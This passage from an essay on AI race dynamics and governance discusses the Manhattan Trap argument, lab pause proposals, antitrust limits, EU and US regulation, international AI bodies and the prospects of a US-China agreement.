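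Overestimating and underestimating the lead are both harmful. Suppose Washington believes it is nine months ahead and spends six of them on safety. If the true figure is four, it finishes two months behind a rival that never slowed down. Now suppose it believes it is four months ahead and spends three on safety. If the true figure is fourteen, it could have done eight more months of safety work and still been three months ahead. Theft can also erase a lead at once, and the government might not notice.

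The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down when safety requires it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants dominance and has shown little concern about alignment. The September accord and the warning channel with China are small signs of concern, but neither requires anyone to slow down. In the Intelligence Rising exercises, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI delayed deployment because of an imminent danger.

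### The Manhattan trap

The lead strategy also depends on the rival not intervening as it falls behind. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But a rival that understands this advantage has a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished.

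Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. First, its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but China would probably notice a project that used so much power, equipment and staff. Third, China might think it could still win, but that requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no lead that let it slow down for safety.

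Their argument raises a problem for the strategy of staying ahead of a rival. A lead long enough to allow careful safety work may also be long enough to frighten the rival into attacking. Tighter security has a similar drawback, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to use force.

Even a winner would face two more dangers. For one state to leap past every other state's army and AI systems, its AI would have to improve extremely fast, leaving engineers little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the engineers did learn to control it, the few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American project meant to protect democracy could then make a coup in the United States much easier.

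In one of their examples, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it accepts the 10% risk and goes ahead. If the true chance of China building it were only 5%, the United States would have doubled its own danger by misjudging China.

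Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game, and that modest trust is enough to avoid it. In their example, each state scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A state that defects alone gets 2, and the state it betrays gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two scores, but the intended order is clear from the text.) With these scores, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will. But the scores are invented, and if defecting alone earned 8, the state would need to be more than 33% sure.

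A supporter of the lead strategy can reasonably reply that Amodei's recent version requires only that democracies avoid falling behind, not that they dominate. A lead of a few months that brings no decisive advantage is unlikely to provoke a war. The trap applies to anyone who expects the winner to rule the world, but mostly not to this more modest position, though it gains democracies only a few months.

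Technical progress has also weakened part of the case for cooperation. In 2024 Katzke and Futerman expected an agreement to be easy to check, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and look different from civilian work. They warned in a footnote that better algorithms could change this. Since then, most of Anthropic's models have needed less computing than outsiders assumed, and commercial labs are automating AI research as part of their ordinary business. A government that wants to ban superintelligence projects can no longer rely on satellites to detect them.

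### Firms that want to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours.

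Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with an employee's access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting evaluators, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

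David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies. But a refusal wouldn't show this, because sincere firms could also have a reason to refuse.

Even a firm that sincerely cares about safety has a reason not to slow down alone. If a lab is two months ahead of its nearest competitor and drops to half speed while the competitor continues at full speed, the competitor passes it after four months. The frontier then moves as fast as before, with a less cautious firm in front. Fortune (2026) describes two AI companies as trying to show concern for safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable product. A firm that loses customers also has less money for safety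 research.

Amodei argues that one firm can improve the others by example. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the rejected companies why, and he says they then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. Example is much less likely to get competitors to slow down, because they gain customers when Anthropic slows down and lose them if they do the same.

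The labs could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but American competition law may forbid it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons, including deals to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like one of these.

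Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other labs then pause similar work until the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but no lab has much reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement would be more effective but carry much more legal risk, because the features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also what a prosecutor would use to prove that the labs had a deal.

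A safety defence to an antitrust claim might also fail. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required labs to stop at certain levels of capability, but Congress could not impose that requirement on a lab in Beijing. Labs that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring.

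The US government can already override its firms. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration calls its pre-release testing framework voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like a licence.

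This shows that a firm's policy is not final even in its own country. It may also have confirmed a belief in Beijing that American labs are arms of the state. An official there could not easily tell whether Washington withdrew the models because they were dangerous or to keep them for itself.

### What one government can achieve

Control over chips is probably the strongest tool any single government has, and even that is shared. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States therefore had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023. China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which electronics makers need. It announced sweeping export controls on these metals in October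 2025, then suspended many of the controls after talks with Trump.

Chip controls can slow a rival down, and they probably account for some of the American lead, but they cannot make the rival develop AI carefully. A lab with too few chips may even skip safety tests to save computing power for training.

Domestic law can do more for safety because a government can punish firms on its own territory. Amodei argued in June 2026 that frontier models should have to pass technical tests before release, as aircraft do. The comparison also shows the limits of national rules. Aviation safety rules work across borders because nearly all countries belong to a convention under which they recognise each other's safety certificates, and a country can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land. A country has no comparable way to block a model that anyone can download, or an attack by AI agents running abroad.

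The European Union has gone furthest in regulating foreign firms. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most large firms want to keep selling in the EU, so they may follow some of the rules everywhere.

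But the AI Act mainly covers what companies sell. It excludes systems for purely military use and does little to regulate research on unreleased models, where AI might first start building its successors. A Chinese lab without European customers also faces little risk of penalties under it.

Together, these tools could make most of the labs in democracies more careful, leaving fewer actors likely to make a bad mistake. In the example of the five labs, if regulation cut the error rate of three of them from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one lab takes an unsafe step would fall from 41% to 24%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the two labs outside the rules.

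### Joint bodies and American opposition

Several international bodies already deal with AI, but none can inspect a lab or stop a training run. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research but may not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

Such a panel could still help with one cause of misperception. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous a system is may each think the other is acting in bad faith, and a shared scientific assessment would give them a starting point for discussion. Climate scientists have produced such assessments for decades through a similar UN panel, although agreement about the science has not made governments cut emissions as fast as they promised. AI also changes much faster than the climate, so a yearly report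 may be out of date by the time it appears.

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. They have tested models jointly to find out why evaluators get different results. But China was not a founding member, so the network did little to help Washington and Beijing agree on what test scores mean.

In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a Chinese alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. It could appeal to developing countries, most of which have no place in the network of institutes. American officials would probably see it as a way for China to write the rules, just as Chinese officials may see the network as an American club. Of all these bodies, only those at the UN were open to both powers from the start, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing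 the UN panel's members.

According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States still opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted, however, that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. In July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards.

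A Chinese official could take Trump's speech as proof that America intends to dominate, but it also fits a government that wants to deal directly with Beijing and exclude other countries. Trump's administration is hostile to UN authority in many fields, and two months before the speech he approved direct talks with China on AI incidents. Xi's support for global rules is no clearer as evidence, because he could express it whether or not China intended to follow them.

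### Whether two countries would be enough

If Washington will accept only bilateral deals, an agreement between the United States and China may be the most anyone can get for now. It would cover nearly all the labs that can train a frontier model.

How well an agreement between the United States and China worked would depend on who else could take a dangerous step. In the earlier example, five actors each wrongly judge an unsafe step safe 10% of the time. If two of them are the United States and China, and they agree that neither will take such a step unless both think it is safe, the chance that both make the mistake is 1%. That is the total risk if the other three cannot build frontier AI. If they can, the chance that someone goes ahead is 28%, compared with 41% without the agreement.

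The number of outsiders able to train advanced models will probably grow. If a training run needs 50,000 chips today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same run will need about 1,850 chips in three years. With a sixfold gain each year, it will need about 230. Many governments and companies could afford either. An agreement would also have to change its limits as the technology improves, since the same number of chips could train far more capable models each year.

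Other countries would have to help even at the start. Inspectors could not count new chips without access to factories in Taiwan. Chinese firms rent computing in third countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A lab that disliked the limits might move to a country that had not signed. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, might fear that the two leaders in AI were dividing the world between them. It might then sabotage their AI projects or help a smaller state start one.

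Nuclear diplomacy offers one example of a deal that stayed too narrow and one that spread. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Most countries joined them, but France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb the following year. The two superpowers agreed on the central terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, then offered other states help with civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections. Nearly every country eventually joined.

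The United States and China could try something similar by giving other countries access to chips and safety methods in return for inspections. Their offer would be worth most while other countries still need American or Chinese technology to reach the frontier.
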